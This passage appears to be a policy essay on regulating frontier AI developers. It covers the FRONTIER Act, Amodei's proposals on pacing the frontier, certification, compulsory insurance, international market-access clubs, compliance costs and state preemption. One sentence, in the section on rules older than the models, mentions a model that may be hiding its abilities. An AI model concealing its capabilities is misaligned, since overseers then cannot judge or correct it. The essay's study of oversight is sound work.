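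The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let outsiders judge the framework itself. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would publish a framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also have to hire an organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Developer B would probably fail that assessment. Two licensed organisations could still disagree about developer A, because the bill as described contains no common pass mark.

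### The proposals of 30 November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. The conduct of Amodei's company, Anthropic, is supposed to show that such rules are workable. For example, Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

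Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out how the law would work. Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block a release, further training or internal use. A developer would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Diario TI adds that developers could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

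The waiting period is the most concrete part, and it imposes a joint delay that companies could not safely arrange among themselves. Anthropic's voluntary trial of the idea lasts only 14 days. A company that waits alone may fall behind, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic asks for more from a law that binds its rivals than it has tried alone.

The essay is much less specific about how safe a model must be. Amodei would let an agency block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but he gives no values for those levels. The agency could therefore set a common test, but his outline does not say what the test would be. Leaving that decision to the agency is reasonable only if it has the staff to do the work.

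thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that the reports and audits will have "teeth". A developer that wanted to satisfy the letter of the law could write a report that revealed very little, and he sees a sign of this in Anthropic's separate framework for California's law. He also thinks that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

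Embedded evaluators also raise a problem of independence. Amodei compares them with bank supervisors, whom The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* considers a textbook case of regulators captured by the industry they oversee. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture could lose a lot of money by writing a harsh report. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer.

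Others want the law to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *Slippery slop*, Khan would first use existing law, urging prosecutors to hold executives responsible for their systems' break-ins. Khan also asks Congress for mandatory testing, independent supervision and perhaps the break-up of the largest companies.

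### Certificates, insurance and market access

Governments can also push developers towards a standard without writing all of it or enforcing it alone. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments license private regulators and let them compete for customers. In a 2025 version by the policy analyst Dean Ball, developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a licensed body's standard would get protection from some lawsuits.

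Protection from damages attracts careless companies better than shared filters do. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay 4 a year in damages, a careless one expects to pay 12, and certification removes three quarters of each amount. The protection is then worth 3 to the careful developer and 9 to the careless one. If certification has a net cost of 6 before counting this protection, the protection is enough to persuade only the careless developer to get certified.

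But a certified developer then has less reason to adopt safeguards the certifier does not check. A safeguard that would have saved the careless developer 8 in damages now saves it only 2, and victims receive 6 less in compensation. Certifiers that compete for customers may also compete to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government would therefore have to be willing to revoke licences. Amodei rejects this bargain and argues that a company should pay for harm caused by its carelessness even if it followed every AI regulation.

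Compulsory insurance, by contrast, makes a developer bear more of the expected cost of the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth 100 could cause a loss of 1,000, and strong safeguards costing 10 a year would cut the annual chance of that loss from 2% to 0.5%. Without insurance, the company can lose only the 100 it owns, so the safeguards cut its expected loss from 2 a year to 0.5. It would spend 10 to save 1.5, so it does not buy them. If it must insure the full 1,000 at a premium equal to the expected loss, the safeguards cut its premium from 20 a year to 5, and the saving of 15 makes them worth buying.

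This works only if the insurer can tell strong safeguards from weak ones. Otherwise it will charge both companies about the same, and neither will have a reason to improve. Mandatory insurance would need something like a common test, and it would give insurers a reason to pay for one. Insurers also cannot cover the worst disasters. Even with their joint compensation fund, American nuclear operators are covered for only about $16 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed combining compulsory insurance for AI with extra damages in smaller cases that nearly became catastrophes. A developer would then pay for part of the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe made it too late to collect.

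Governments can also act together. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whole countries for how well they regulate AI. Participating countries would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Suppose a developer earns 4, 3 and 2 in three countries, and meeting the standard costs it 6. If only one country required the standard, the developer would leave that market rather than comply. If all three required it, the developer would lose 9 by leaving, so it would comply.

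Such an arrangement resembles Nordhaus's climate club, except that it offers market access instead of low tariffs. It would put little pressure on a developer that earns its money elsewhere, or on one that gives its model away, because people can download an open-weight model across any border. It could also become protectionist. World trade rules allow restrictions that protect human life but not disguised discrimination, so members could defend their restrictions more easily if they used a published test and applied it equally to foreign and domestic developers.

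### Can a small company afford it?

The usual reply to David Sacks's objection about fixed costs is to exempt small companies, and legislators have mostly done so. Amodei's principles cover only frontier developers. The main duties in California's transparency law apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The act's top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

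An assessment costing $20 million a year would take 4% of a company's revenue at California's threshold and 0.4% at the FRONTIER Act's top tier. On those figures, the objection is weak for the companies the laws cover, though 4% is not trivial for a company that is still losing money.

A shortage of qualified assessors could hurt small companies more than the fee. Amuseonx imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment requires a nine-month wait. A start-up may go bankrupt during a wait that a company with years of cash can survive. The FRONTIER Act would have a government watchdog check the market for assessors every year. It could also set a deadline for each assessment and let a public laboratory step in when private ones are full.

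Exempting small companies leaves a gap, though, because attackers can choose the weakest model regardless of its developer's revenue. The law could require only large developers to publish frameworks and pay for audits, but require any model that showed dangerous capabilities to pass a basic safeguard test, whoever made it. FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks suggests that such a test costs tens of thousands of dollars per model once the tools are built. A government could easily afford to pay that for every small developer.

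### When the rules are older than the models

A legislature may take years to pass a law, but AI models change every few months. Lawfare warns that the definitions in many bills may not fit future systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) objects to thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model, the other models it works with and the computing power it uses while running. The paper proposes regulating large developers as companies, as the law does with banks and insurers. This approach would stay relevant longer than a training threshold, but it would not cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

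Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, worried that early rules, or even early pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and hinder progress. He preferred to let companies try out rough commitments and improve them, much as they do with their products. His argument still holds where nobody knows what works, as with a model that may be hiding its abilities. It is weaker for jailbreaks that some developers blocked in 2025 and others had not blocked a year later.

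A statute can last longer if it sets the duty and leaves the test to an agency. The law might require a model to withstand a skilled team seeking help with a biological weapon, while the agency replaces the attacks and raises the team's budget each year. If the test lapsed every two years unless the agency renewed it, an obsolete version would not stay in force merely because nobody had repealed it. Senator Maria Cantwell's outline of October 2026 relies on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes this because the Institute revises its standards continuously and usually keeps them voluntary. The continuous revision is worth copying, but the test should be compulsory, because the developer with the weakest safeguards could ignore a voluntary standard however often it was revised.

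### Fifty states, and other countries

Developers complain about having to follow many different laws at once. Sacks has cited 1,200 state AI bills as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions", but developers don't have to follow a bill unless it is enacted. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* relies on a survey that found 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

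Developers can easily accommodate some differences between those laws. In *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, lockestep1776 notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. He objects that New York has thereby set the rule for companies based in California. That is a fair complaint about who decides, but the burden on the developer is small.

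If five governments each demand their own $20 million assessment, a developer pays $100 million, rather than the $20 million it would pay if they accepted each other's results. Governments could accept a shared result even if they disagreed about the pass mark, since each could apply its own to the same score.

Congress could instead override state laws, a step American lawyers call preemption. The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from adding duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, one of its sponsors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia opposed a proposal to override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

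Anthropic's position seems to have moved too. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* criticises a draft that the company had circulated in Congress, which would have overridden more state law than the FRONTIER Act would and had weaker enforcement. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's reply that preemption should be narrow and that it would revise the text. Amodei's November essay then said that a federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A floor binds careless developers in states with no AI law and lets states correct a federal standard that turns out to be too weak, although some duplication remains.

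Following the strictest rule does not help when two laws contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said in the debate that some laws make a service check its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. AI developers could face the same problem if one government required them to keep conversations for a year to help trace attackers and another required them to delete the same conversations after a month. American courts can settle such a conflict between a state and the federal government. No court has authority over both the United States and the European Union, so their governments would have to agree on an exception, or the developer would have to run a different safeguard in each place.
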